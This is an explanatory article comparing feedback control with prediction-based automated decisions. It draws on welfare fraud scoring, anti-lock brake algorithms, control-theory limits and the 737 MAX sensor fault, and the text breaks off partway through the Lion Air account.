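# When automated decisions can be trusted under uncertainty: feedback control, data-driven prediction and their safeguards

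## Control by feedback and decision by prediction

An automated decision is a choice that a machine makes without a person considering the case at the time. Brakes, thermostats and autopilots make such decisions, as do the computer models used by banks, hospitals and welfare offices. Almost none of these systems has complete information about the conditions it will meet. One way to handle this uncertainty is feedback control, which means acting, measuring the result and correcting the next action, repeatedly. Another is to predict how a case will turn out from records of earlier cases, and to act on the prediction. Both can work well, but they fail in different ways, and a safeguard that suits one may do little for the other.

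### A brake and a benefit score

Suppose a driver brakes hard on dry concrete and the road turns to ice. The brake pressure is now far too high, and without anti-lock brakes the wheels lock and stay locked until the driver reacts. This example comes from a December 2001 letter by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration), on what counts as an anti-lock brake for heavy vehicles; cars use the same principle. The brake's controller measures how fast each wheel turns, not how slippery the road is. A wheel that slows much more sharply than the vehicle is about to lock, whatever the cause, so the controller reduces the pressure and restores it once the wheel has recovered. If it reduces the pressure too much, the wheel's speed shows that almost at once too. An error usually means a moment of poor braking, and the people in and around the vehicle bear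 the consequences.

According to *rotterdam risk score*, a web page about the system, the city of Rotterdam used an automated system between 2017 and 2021 to give welfare recipients risk scores, and investigated the people with the highest scores. The model calculated each score from recorded facts about a person, using a rule fitted to earlier cases; it did not measure fraud. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the code, training data and model through freedom-of-information law, and concluded that the model appeared to discriminate by gender and language skill. In the journalists' tests, according to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), a non-Dutch mother short of money was among the highest-risk profiles, and her score was higher still if she was young and spoke little Dutch.

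The office discovers that a score was too high only when an investigation turns up nothing, and by then the recipient has already gone through the investigation. If a score is too low, the error stays hidden because nobody investigates. In both cases, later scores are unaffected until someone gathers the results and refits the model. Meanwhile the recipient bears the error, and the office that relies on the score may not notice it.

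### With and without a loop

Feedback control repeatedly measures the result of an action and uses that measurement to correct the next action. Engineers also call it closed-loop control, because the signal goes from the controller to the machine and back through a sensor. NHTSA's rule *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995) required anti-lock brakes on such vehicles. It was based on a decision that the brakes must work in a closed loop, because a vehicle may meet so many different surfaces.

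The sensor has to measure the right quantity. The 2001 letter concerned a valve that Air Brake Systems was selling as an anti-lock brake. The company's theory was that slightly uneven brake drums send pulses of air pressure back through the brake lines as they turn. NHTSA answered that a wheel with four uneven spots would give the same pulses as a wheel with one spot turning four times as fast, and that a locked wheel would give none. It refused to accept the valve partly because the company had not shown that it sensed the rate of rotation.

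A decision is open-loop when a system makes it from a prediction and carries it out, and no measured result corrects it in time. Even if Rotterdam had refitted its model every year, the score would still have been open-loop for the person under investigation, because the correction would have come too late for them.

A textbook chapter, Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, compares the two on a cruise control, the device that holds a car at a chosen speed. In its simplified car, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill grade takes away 5 mph. With throttle $u$, grade $w$ in percent and speed $y$:

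$$y = 10u - 5w$$

The open-loop controller works out the throttle from the speed the driver wants, $r$, by setting $u = r/10$. On the flat the car then does exactly $r$. On a 1% climb a car set to 65 mph does 60, an error of 7.69%, and nothing in the controller responds. The feedback controller reads the speedometer and sets $u = 10(r - y)$, so that the throttle opens further as the car falls behind. Put that into the first equation, solve for $y$, and the result is

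$$y = \frac{100r - 5w}{101}$$

The same hill now slows the car by 5/101 of a mile per hour, which is 0.0769% of its speed. Even on a flat road, this car settles at about 64.4 mph, so the designer has to set the target slightly above 65 to get 65. Neither controller has any information about the hill. The open-loop controller is accurate only where the road matches its built-in assumption, while the feedback controller responds to the loss of speed, whatever the cause. *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms* (Antsaklis, 2011) gives this kind of uncertainty as the reason engineers use feedback. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to another control textbook, lists instability and sensor noise among the drawbacks of feedback.

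### Mixtures

Pure cases of either kind are less common than the definitions suggest. The Pearson chapter compares feedback on present measurements alone to driving in thick fog, and a designer who has information about what lies ahead will use it. Power station operators, for instance, know the daily cycle of demand, so they can raise more steam before the load arrives. A controller may also take measurements only occasionally. *Model Predictive Control*, a chapter in a book on control theory, describes one that takes a reading, computes a series of actions, applies several of them without measuring, and then takes another reading. Lengthening the gap between readings moves this controller from feedback towards open-loop decision.

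Other systems use prediction to set the target for a feedback loop. Some thermostats use a motion detector to learn when people tend to be at home, and choose the temperature accordingly. An ordinary feedback loop then holds the room at that temperature. If the learned pattern is wrong, the loop will still accurately hold the wrong temperature, such as 55°F when people are home.

The stakes are higher in a self-driving car, where learned models identify and track the objects around the car and a controller steers and brakes. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) recounts a fatal collision in which a car in automatic mode did not brake for an unusually high, white truck under a bright sky. Feedback control of the brakes, however good, has no effect until the system decides to brake. The paper also describes surgical robots that compute a plan for a row of stitches.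 Because tissue moves during the operation, the system has to track the plan and update it as the work goes on, which adds feedback to what would otherwise be a one-off prediction. Since systems like these combine feedback and prediction, each decision inside them has to be classified separately.

### Risk, uncertainty and harm

In everyday speech, a risk is anything bad that might happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five common meanings, and the standard technical one in many disciplines is expected loss. When the probabilities of the outcomes are known, it is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability.

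Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which leaves the probabilities themselves unknown or only partly known. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) contrasts a bet at the roulette table, where the odds are known, with the choice between two dinner parties, where they are not. Hansson adds that hardly any real decision is like the roulette bet. Engineers who treat a decision as one under risk, as if its probabilities were known, are choosing to simplify it.

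Some decision theorists reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty and hold that probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty. Varshney and Alemzadeh mention this view but keep the distinction. The best argument for keeping it is probably Hansson's thought experiment about an unsinkable ship. An analyst calculates that the ship has an extremely low probability of sinking, and that lifeboats would cost more than 1,000 million dollars per expected life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer would still install the lifeboats. The calculation may be wrong, and it is hard to see how the analyst could accurately adjust it for that possibility. A committed probabilist can reply that the engineer just assigns a higher probability to sinking than the analyst does. Perhaps so, but the engineer has no data from which to derive that probability, which is the situation the word "uncertainty"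 describes.

Harm is an unwanted outcome whose severity exceeds a threshold. Society sets that threshold, though not very consistently. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that people tolerate hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft.

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, used the distinction between risk and uncertainty to explain the methods of safety engineers. In the thesis *Safety and decision-making*, Möller argues that risk reduction alone cannot fully explain those methods. Varshney and Alemzadeh apply the distinction to machine learning, the fitting of models to data, and define safety as minimizing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms.

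An anti-lock brake reduces uncertainty by acting, since every change of pressure produces a new measurement. This is acceptable because a moment of wrong pressure usually does no harm. Discovering that a fraud score was wrong through a wrongful investigation does much more harm.

### What a low average error leaves open

A learned model has no such stream of corrections to draw on, so its designers lean on its record. Training usually means searching among many possible models for the one with the smallest average error on past cases. That average is the empirical risk:

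$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of past cases, $x_i$ is the recorded facts about case $i$, $y_i$ is what actually happened, and $h(x_i)$ is what the model $h$ predicts. The loss $L$ measures how far the prediction is from the outcome, such as by the square of the difference. Varshney (2016) explains in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* that as $m$ grows, the empirical risk approaches the true risk, which is the expected loss over all the cases that the same source could produce.

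This guarantee is useful, but it concerns an average. If a model was wrong in 100 of 10,000 past cases, and $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the empirical risk is 0.01. It is the same whether the 100 errors are scattered at random or cover every member of some group of 100 people. In the second case, the model will almost certainly be wrong about a new member of that group. $L$ also does not measure harm, since the same error can be a nuisance for one person and a disaster for another.

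The guarantee also lapses when new cases come from a different source than the training data, a problem called distribution shift. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a project to predict which IBM employees would resign within six months. A few features that predicted well turned out to reflect contracts that required people to stay for a fixed time after IBM bought their company. The pattern was real in the records but would not hold in future. The team noticed it because they had insisted on a model whose rules people could read; the average error would not have revealed it.

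Data can be too sparse even when conditions have not changed. Varshney and Alemzadeh give the example of an employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion, in a data set with nobody similar. The model will still produce an answer, but that answer depends on the mathematical form its designers chose and hardly at all on evidence. Using a model only a few times is also risky, because good and bad luck even out only over many cases. Varshney argues that doctors who will use a diagnostic model on a handful of patients should be more concerned about its largest error than its average error.

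Amsterdam's Smart Check model picked out benefit applications for an employee to examine. It used 15 data points and learned from historical data, according to the city's register entry. The city found bias in testing and revised the model. But in a pilot on live applications some bias remained, including bias against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's introduction to an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

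### Four strategies for safety

Engineers dealt with hazards of unknown probability long before learned models existed. Möller and Hansson collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four categories. Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of guarding against it, for example by replacing a flammable material with a fireproof one. Safety reserves are strength beyond the expected need, as when engineers design a bridge to carry twice the greatest load it will bear in practice. Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it stops working, as an electrical fuse does by cutting the current. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the device, such as training its users or posting a warning sign.

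Safety reserves show why such methods suit epistemic uncertainty in particular. Hansson lists five sources of failure that a structure's extra strength is meant to cover. Two of them, heavier loads and weaker materials than foreseen, can be treated at least partly with statistics. The other three are an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, an unknown failure mechanism, and human error. Doubling the structure's strength helps against all five, even though there are no meaningful probabilities for the last three.

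Varshney and Alemzadeh find a counterpart in machine learning for each category. A model that people can understand and that uses only features that cause the outcome comes closest to inherently safe design. The counterpart of a safety reserve is to choose the model that performs best under the worst plausible conditions, rather than the one that performs best on average. A model can fail safely by withholding its answer and passing the case to a person. Open data are a procedural safeguard because they let outsiders audit a system.

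The categories overlap. Varshney and Alemzadeh classify a boiler's safety valve as safe fail, whereas Hansson's 2006 list puts it under negative feedback. The valve opens because the pressure is too high, and needs no prediction of why it rose. The choice of safeguard also depends on time, because handing a case to a person works only where the decision can wait. Varshney and Alemzadeh conclude that on a scale of milliseconds the only options left are ones like the dead man's handle, which stops a train when the driver falls asleep.

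## How anti-lock braking finds the grip of an unknown road

An anti-lock brake works on this millisecond scale. Without measuring how slippery the road is, it keeps each tyre near the greatest braking force the road allows. The way tyres grip makes this possible.

### Slip and friction

A tyre produces braking force only when its wheel turns more slowly than the car's speed would require. Wheel slip measures the shortfall:

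$$\lambda = \frac{v - \omega r}{v}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $\omega$ is the rate at which the wheel turns and $r$ is the wheel's radius, so $\omega r$ is the wheel's rolling speed. Slip is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked wheel. If the car is moving at 25 m/s and the wheel is rolling at 22.5 m/s, the slip is 0.1, or 10%.

The braking force is $\mu(\lambda)N$, where $N$ is the load on the wheel and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, which depends on the slip $\lambda$. As slip increases from zero, friction rises steeply to a peak and then falls towards its value for a locked wheel. *Rubber friction and tire dynamics* (Persson, 2010) attributes part of this fall to heat. Each block of tread is relatively cool when it first touches the road, and grips well. Once it has slid typically between a millimetre and a centimetre, the points of contact have heated up and the grip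 drops.

The height of the friction peak and the slip at which it occurs vary a good deal, so no single slip target set at the factory would be right for every road. *An Exploration-Exploitation Approach to Anti-lock Brake Systems* (Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses model roads with a peak friction of 1.3 at 15% slip when dry, 0.8 at 10.4% when wet and 0.3 at 18% under snow. In Persson's simulated tyre, the peak is at about 5.7% slip. Tyre pressure and temperature also change the curve, so *Hybrid modelling and limit cycle analysis for a class of five-phase ABS* (Pasillas-Lépine, 2006) treats it as unknown.

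Missing the peak can be costly. With constant friction, a car stops in a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². Assume, for illustration, a road with a peak friction of 0.60 and a locked-wheel friction of 0.45. From 25 m/s (90 km/h), a car that stays at the peak stops in about 53 m, and a car with locked wheels needs about 71 m. At the point where the car with the better grip has stopped, the one with locked wheels is still doing 12.5 m/s, half its original speed. The 53 m is a best case, since no real controller stays exactly at the peak.

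A locked wheel also makes the car hard to steer, because a tyre's sideways force falls as its slip increases. *Adaptation of hybrid five-phase ABS algorithms for experimental validation* (Gerard, Pasillas-Lépine and colleagues, 2010) lists steering and stability as the first purpose of anti-lock brakes and short stops as the second.

### Why a wheel past the peak locks quickly

Two torques act on a braking wheel. Friction with the road keeps it turning and the brake slows it down. If $I$ is the wheel's moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in rotation) and $T$ is the brake torque, then

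$$I\frac{d\omega}{dt} = r\mu(\lambda)N - T$$

When slip is below the value at which friction peaks, a little extra brake torque slows the wheel and increases the slip. Friction rises with the slip until its torque balances the brake torque again, so the wheel settles at a slightly higher slip. Past the peak, more slip reduces friction, so the gap between the two torques widens and the wheel slows faster and faster until it locks.

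The Jaguar XJ that Sullivan and colleagues simulate has wheels with a radius of 0.29 m and a moment of inertia of 1.25 kg m², and a quarter of its weight is about 4,500 N. Suppose the brake torque balances the road's friction at a friction coefficient of 0.60, and the car then runs onto a patch where the coefficient is only 0.30. The brake torque is now about 390 N m too high, so the wheel's rolling speed falls at roughly 90 m/s², from 25 m/s to a standstill in just over a quarter of a second. The car itself can slow at only about 3 m/s² on that surface, so it loses less than 1 m/s in the same time. A car cannot slow at anything like 90 m/s², so a wheel that does must be about to lock.

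The equation also shows why low speeds are harder for the controller. Over a short time the car's speed hardly changes, and the rate at which slip grows is then

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{r}{Iv}\left(T - r\mu(\lambda)N\right)$$

Since $v$ is in the denominator, the same excess torque makes slip grow twice as fast at half the speed. In Persson's simulations, a controller that adjusted the brakes every 0.03 seconds let the slip swing more widely as the car slowed.

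### One cycle of a threshold algorithm

Pasillas-Lépine gives two reasons why it is difficult to measure slip and hold it at the value where friction peaks. It is not clear how to estimate slip precisely, because that requires the car's speed, and the slip at which friction peaks is generally unknown. Persson reports that most cars instead track how sharply each wheel slows down or speeds up, and change the brake pressure when that rate crosses set thresholds, although manufacturers keep their algorithms secret. Pasillas-Lépine designed a simplified five-phase threshold algorithm to explain mathematically why such methods work, rather than to outperform existing ones.

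The algorithm uses the wheel's relative acceleration, which is the acceleration of its rolling speed minus the car's acceleration. This is positive when the wheel is regaining speed relative to the car and negative when it is slowing more sharply than the car. The car's own deceleration is also uncertain, but it is seldom much above 10 m/s² even on a dry road, well below the thresholds that Pasillas-Lépine used in simulation.

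A cycle begins when the driver has braked so hard that the wheel has passed the peak. With the thresholds from that simulation, it goes as follows:

1. The controller quickly lowers the brake torque until the wheel's relative acceleration reaches +27.5 m/s².
2. It then holds the torque constant while the wheel regains speed and the slip falls.
3. If the relative acceleration climbs to +39.5 m/s², the controller raises the torque until the figure is back at +27.5, and holds again. Without this step the wheel would recover too far, and the car would take longer to stop.
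4. When the relative acceleration has dropped to +20 m/s², the controller quickly raises the torque until the wheel is slowing relative to the car, at −20 m/s².
5. It holds the torque constant again while the slip grows. At −27.5 m/s² it lowers the torque, and the cycle starts over.

The controller finds the peak of the friction curve during the periods of constant torque. When $T$ is constant, friction is the only term in the wheel equation that changes much, so the wheel's acceleration rises and falls with it. During recovery, slip starts above the peak and decreases, so the acceleration climbs until the tyre reaches the peak and then drops. Because the acceleration started at +27.5, it can drop to +20 only when the slip is already below the peak, so the controller brakes harder at that point.

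The same reasoning works in reverse once the torque has gone back up. The relative acceleration starts at −20, with the slip below the peak. It moves towards zero as the grip improves, then turns back once the slip has passed the peak. It reaches −27.5 only when friction has fallen below its value at the start of the hold, so the slip must be past the peak, where the wheel would lock. The controller never needs to calculate the peak's height or the slip at which it occurs.

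On a graph of slip against relative acceleration, the wheel's state circles the best braking point, where friction is greatest and relative acceleration is zero. Engineers call such a loop a limit cycle if nearby paths converge to it. Pasillas-Lépine worked out how the slip at one point in a cycle determines the slip at the same point in the next, and used the result to choose thresholds for which the wheel settles into the most efficient cycle. In theory, lower thresholds would make the loop as small as the designer likes, but in a real vehicle they would also make the controller react to sensor noise.

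The algorithm does rely on some assumptions about the road. Friction has to fall far enough beyond the peak for the wheel's deceleration to reach the threshold at which the controller lowers the torque. For the thresholds above, the condition is

$$\frac{r^2N}{I}\left(\mu_{\text{peak}} - \mu_{\text{locked}}\right) > 27 \text{ m/s}^2$$

For the Jaguar's wheel, the fraction is about 300 m/s², so friction must fall by at least 0.09. The road in the stopping example meets this condition because its friction falls by 0.15. Ice typically has no clear peak and doesn't meet it, so the wheel could lock without triggering a release. Pasillas-Lépine addresses this by raising the torque slowly during the last phase instead of holding it constant, so that the wheel's deceleration still reaches the threshold.

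The analysis also assumes straight-line braking at high speed on a surface that does not change. The five-phase version cannot handle a sudden change of surface. Ait-Hammouda and Pasillas-Lépine had designed an eleven-phase version for that case in 2004.

### The algorithm on a real tyre

Pasillas-Lépine tested the algorithm only in simulation. Gerard and colleagues then tried it at Delft University of Technology, with a real tyre and a hydraulic disc brake, on a steel drum 2.5 m across. At first the controller got stuck in one phase or another instead of cycling.

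The main cause was delay. The brake pressure responded about 7 milliseconds after the command, and could rise by at most 750 bar per second and fall by at most 500. Smoothing the acceleration signal added about 5 milliseconds at 18 m/s, and the tyre took time to deform before its force changed. The signal needed some smoothing because irregularities in the tyre made the measured acceleration oscillate with every turn of the wheel. Even after smoothing, the oscillations had a range of 4 m/s², so the team set the thresholds 20 m/s² apart.

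Gerard and colleagues found two ways to deal with the delays. One was to change the pressure more slowly as the acceleration approached a threshold, but to keep changing it until the acceleration crossed it. The wheel then cycled reliably, with slip ranging from 5% to 40% around a peak at about 10%, and the cycle depended little on the condition of the brake. But the acceleration still overshot the thresholds by a wide margin, and the method had many settings to tune.

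The other way was to calculate the required pressure change from the wheel equation and make it in one step. This kept the acceleration much closer to the thresholds, and so lost less braking force. But the calculation needs the torque that the brake produces per unit of pressure, and on the rig this rose by about 30% in four seconds of heavy braking as the brake heated up. If the calculated step was too small, the next phase might never start. The step is a small open-loop decision inside a feedback loop, and it depends on a torque figure that the rest of the algorithm doesn't need.

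With both methods, the measured cycle went round the best braking point, even though the controller had no information about the tyre's friction curve. This is good evidence that the principle works despite real delays and noise, but weaker evidence about stopping distances, because the drum turned at constant speed and the team had not tried to tune the controller for best performance.

Testing on a moving car is also more dangerous, since a fault in the controller can make the car spin. *Longitudinal Control for Autonomous Racing with Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2025) describes how the developers of a driverless racing car began testing at low speed, with the brakes balanced so that the front wheels would lock first. This would keep the car stable even if the anti-lock controller failed. They then raised the speed and shifted the braking towards the rear in steps.

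### Controllers that estimate the slip

Sullivan and colleagues object to threshold controllers because a wheel deceleration that suits snow may leave the car sliding or under-braking on other surfaces. This objection would be decisive against a controller that tried to hold one deceleration everywhere, but it is weaker against the five-phase algorithm, which uses changes in acceleration to find the peak. That algorithm still loses some braking force because, like other threshold controllers, it spends much of each cycle away from the peak.

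Persson's simulations show roughly how much knowing the peak shortens braking. A controller that was given the slip at the peak slowed a car from 27 to 10 m/s in 1.775 seconds. Another, which had to infer which side of the peak it was on from whether force and slip were changing in the same direction, took 1.949 seconds, about 10% longer. Even the first controller's average friction was about 13% below the peak. Both controllers also had access to the current slip, which an ordinary car does not measure.

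Sullivan and colleagues' controller tries to estimate the missing information using a particle filter, a method that keeps many candidate descriptions of the situation at once. Each candidate combines a car speed, wheel speeds and a friction curve. When new measurements arrive, the filter gives more weight to the candidates that predicted them well. The controller then predicts the results of several changes in brake torque. It ranks a change higher if it should bring the braking force close to the estimated maximum, and lower if the gap between the two is uncertain. It therefore sometimes chooses a torque partly for what it will reveal about the road.

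In simulation, this controller stopped a car from 20 m/s in 24.45 m. Two extremum-seeking controllers, which search for the peak by varying the slip and observing the effect, took 2.09 m and 1.56 m longer to stop the car. Neither was a production anti-lock system, so the result does not show an advantage over the brakes in ordinary cars. The simulation also gave the controller noisy measurements of the car's speed, which a threshold algorithm does not need.

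In one test, the simulated road changed from dry to wet half a second into the stop. By then the filter's candidates had all gathered around the dry-road values, and for more than a second none of them included the true friction. The estimate took nearly 1.5 seconds to recover, a long time in an emergency stop. Sullivan and colleagues then made the filter restart with a wide spread of road conditions whenever its uncertainty exceeded the initial level. With that change, it settled on the wet road within about 0.1 seconds.

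In *Recent Advancements in Continuous Wheel Slip Control*, Savitski, Ivanov and colleagues (2019) tested controllers on a real SUV with fast electro-hydraulic brakes. The controllers, which continuously track a target slip, shortened stops by up to 31% on slippery surfaces and up to 9% on surfaces with good grip, compared with an industrial rule-based controller on the same brakes. They adapted the target slip and estimated the car's speed without unusual sensors.

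These are the developers' best results from tests of their own designs, but they suggest that the threshold method leaves some grip unused. An earlier controller by the same group did well on wet basalt tiles but needed retuning for surfaces with more grip. Savitski and colleagues acknowledge that continuous controllers can brake too weakly when a slippery road suddenly becomes grippy, whereas rule-based ones detect such changes reliably.

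### What the brakes cannot sense or decide

An anti-lock brake senses how fast the wheels rotate, as the definition in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires. But slip also depends on the car's speed, which the wheel sensors can't measure when all four wheels are slipping. A reading of 20 m/s at every wheel could mean that the car is travelling at 20 m/s with no slip or at 25 m/s with 20% slip.

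Repeatedly lowering the brake pressure also helps the system estimate the car's speed, because a wheel that has recovered from slipping rolls at nearly that speed. Savitski and colleagues found that even their continuous controllers had to release the wheels from time to time to get this estimate, and needed a sensor for the car's deceleration. They expect that bearings that measure the forces on a wheel could eventually remove the need to know the car's speed. For now, ordinary cars do not measure the friction force directly either. An anti-lock brake also has no information about the road ahead, so it can respond to a patch of ice only once a wheel is on it.

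The driver, not the anti-lock system, chooses when to brake and where to go. Gerard (2011), in *Global Chassis Control and Braking Control using Tyre Forces Measurement*, describes a car as having two feedback loops, one inside the other. The driver closes the outer loop by watching the road and using the pedals and steering wheel. The electronics close the inner loop, which is usually at least ten times faster, and make the car respond more predictably to the driver. The scheme would be the same if software replaced the driver. In either case, an anti-lock brake can limit the braking the driver has asked for and preserve enough sideways grip to steer round an obstacle, but the driver, whether human or software, still has to detect the obstacle and steer.

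## Why feedback tolerates uncertainty, and what breaks it

An anti-lock brake can work on an unknown road because its feedback loop corrects for most of what its designer got wrong. A short calculation shows how much the loop can correct, and also that it depends heavily on its sensor.

### The loop in numbers

Call the target $r$, the measured result $y$ and the controller's command $u$. The process, such as a car's engine, turns the command into a result, $y = Gu$. The controller multiplies the remaining error by a factor $K$, so $u = K(r - y)$. Putting the second equation into the first gives $y = GK(r - y)$, and solving for $y$ gives

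$$y = \frac{GK}{1 + GK}\,r$$

In Pearson's cruise control, $G$ and $K$ are both 10, so $GK$ is 100. On a flat road the car reaches 100/101, or 0.990, of the target speed. If the engine is half as responsive as the designer believed, $GK$ drops to 50 and the car reaches 50/51, or 0.980, of the target. With a target of 65 mph, the weaker engine slows the car by about 0.6 mph. With the open-loop controller, the same car would travel at 32.5 mph.

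The fraction stays close to 1 as long as $GK$ is large, and the designer doesn't need to know exactly how large. What is left over is the sensitivity function:

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + GK}$$

It measures how much of a disturbance remains after the loop has responded. With $GK$ at 100, $S$ is 1/101, which is the share of the hill's effect that remained in Pearson's example. $S$ also measures how strongly the result depends on the process. If $T$ stands for $GK/(1+GK)$, differentiating with respect to $G$ gives

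$$\frac{dT}{T} = S\,\frac{dG}{G}$$

so that a 1% change in the engine's response changes the car's speed by about 0.01%.

Many controllers also remove the small error that remains on the flat. They add up the error over time and include the total in the command, so the command keeps growing until the error is zero. For a constant target, this has the same effect as an infinite $GK$.

*Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists making good systems from bad components among the strengths of feedback. But sensor noise and the risk of instability both limit how far $K$ can be raised to achieve this.

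### Why the gain cannot be enormous

The calculation so far assumes that the controller sees the result of a command at once. Suppose a shower's controller reads the water temperature every second and corrects for the full error. If the water starts 10 °C too cold and the readings are fresh, one correction removes the error. If each reading is one second old, the first correction still brings the water to the right temperature, but the next reading shows the earlier cold water, so the controller adds another 10 °C and makes the water too hot. The error repeats the cycle −10, 0, +10, +10, 0, −10 °C indefinitely.

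The swings die out if the controller corrects by half the error instead, and grow if it corrects by more than the whole error. With readings two seconds old, they die out only if the correction is below about 62% of the error. Delay therefore limits how strongly a controller can correct, whether the delay comes from a slow sensor or a slow valve.

The machine's own power also limits what feedback can correct. *Control System Synthesis Basics II* (Kergus and Åström, 2020) uses the function $K/(1+GK)$ to describe how a target translates into a command, and points to the actuator's limits at that step. When $GK$ is large, the function is close to $1/G$, so the controller commands whatever the process needs to reach the target. On a climb of $w$ percent, Pearson's car needs a throttle angle of $6.5 + 0.5w$ degrees to do 65 mph. Assume, for illustration, that the throttle opens to 10 degrees at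 most. That is enough for a 7% climb. On a 9% climb the car slows to 55 mph, and the throttle stays at 10 degrees although the controller commands 100. Beyond 7%, each further 1% of grade slows the car by the full 5 mph, as it would without feedback.

If the controller adds up its errors, the total keeps growing during the climb, and the throttle then stays open at the top until the total has run down. Engineers call this windup, and usually stop the total from growing while the actuator is at its limit.

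A subtler limit concerns how quickly disturbances change. A loop has plenty of time to respond to a long hill but very little to respond to a rapid series of bumps, so $G$, $K$ and $S$ all depend on the frequency $\omega$ at which a disturbance rises and falls. Write $|S(j\omega)|$ for the factor by which the loop shrinks or magnifies a disturbance of that frequency. In the 1940s Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, showed that for a large class of loops

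$$\int_0^\infty \ln |S(j\omega)|\, d\omega = 0$$

The logarithm is negative where the loop reduces disturbances and positive where it magnifies them, and the two areas must cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because lowering $S$ at some frequencies raises it at others.

Suppose a designer cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size at every frequency up to 1 radian per second. The negative area is $\ln 0.1$, about −2.3. If the positive area spreads evenly over the next 10 radians per second, the loop magnifies disturbances there by 26%. If it is confined to the next 2, the loop more than triples them. Spreading the area over a wider band reduces the magnification, but a controller can act only up to a certain frequency. Lund University's *Fundamental Limitations* (2019) attributes this limit to model uncertainty, measurement noise and limits on the control signal.

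Lag causes the magnification. When a disturbance alternates so fast that the correction arrives half a cycle late, the correction pushes in the same direction as the disturbance.

Bode's result holds when the loop is stable, the process is stable without control, and the response $GK$ falls off fast enough at high frequencies. Chen, in *Principles of Feedback Design*, observes that practical mechanical systems have small gains at high frequencies, and that these gains usually fall steeply. Kergus and Åström's cruise control model is too simple for the result to apply. It treats the car as a mass with drag that responds immediately to force, and a higher $K$ reduces disturbances at every frequency. A real engine takes time to build up force, and adding this lag to the model brings back the waterbed effect. For a process that is unstable without control, the integral is greater than zero, so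 magnification outweighs reduction. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, derived the result again and related the integral to the difference in speed between the closed loop and the process alone.

### An optimal controller with no margin

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a leading method of the 1970s, uses optimization to settle these trade-offs. It starts from a model of the process and its noise, estimates the state of the machine from noisy measurements, and chooses the commands that keep a combined measure of error and effort as low as possible on average. When a controller of this family can measure the whole state directly, it has a guaranteed safety margin, which means the loop remains stable even if the process responds only half as strongly as the model assumes.

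*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no stability margins are guaranteed once the controller has to estimate the state.

The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one command and one noisy measurement. Two numbers determine the design. One is $q$, the weight on errors relative to effort, and the other is $\sigma$, the strength of the random disturbances. Let $m$ be the factor by which the command acts more strongly on the real process than on the model. Doyle's formulas make the loop unstable when

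$$m > 1 + \frac{1}{df}, \qquad f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \quad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

With $q$ and $\sigma$ both equal to 1, a process about 5.6% more responsive than the model is enough to cause instability. With both equal to 1,000, a difference of less than 0.1% is enough. The controller is still optimal for its model, but no real machine matches its model that closely, so the controller is useless in practice.

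Doyle's counterexample shows that combining feedback with optimization does not automatically make a controller tolerant of model errors, so designers have to design for that tolerance. It does not show that every optimal controller is fragile, and Doyle advised testing the margins of each design. Doyle also suggested designing as if there were extra noise, so that the estimator relies less on its model.

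### When the sensor is wrong

Delay, weak actuators and thin margins usually reveal themselves, because the result wanders off target and the sensor shows it. A false measurement is worse. Suppose the sensor reads $b$ too high, so that the controller works with $y + b$ instead of $y$. The same algebra gives

$$y = \frac{GK}{1 + GK}\,(r - b)$$

If the sensor is biased, feedback holds the car close to the wrong speed. When the speedometer reads 5 mph too high, Pearson's car settles at 59.4 mph instead of 64.4, while the display shows 64.4. Increasing $K$ only moves the car closer to 60 mph. The open-loop controller is unaffected because it doesn't use the speedometer.

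Tuning cannot remove this problem. The factor $GK/(1+GK)$ equals $1 - S$, so the smaller a designer makes $S$ to suppress errors about the process, the more completely the sensor's errors pass into the result. Designers can keep out rapid sensor noise by making $GK$ small at high frequencies, but a constant offset still affects the result because the loop responds to it as it would to a real change in speed.

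### One angle-of-attack sensor

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which 346 people died, began with a false measurement. The aircraft had a new function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked in manual flight with the wing flaps up. If the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

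The Indonesian transport safety committee (KNKT) investigated the first crash. Its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) explains that the aircraft, a Lion Air 737 MAX, had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only the one belonging to whichever flight control computer was in charge of that flight. On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor. The replacement read 21° too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it, and nobody noticed the error during installation.

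On the next flight, the captain's control column shook from take-off, the standard warning of a stall, and MCAS began to push the nose down. After about 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations, the crew switched off the stabilizer's electric motor. They flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabilizer by hand. They reported some of the faults in the aircraft's log but didn't mention the shaking column or that they had switched off the motor.

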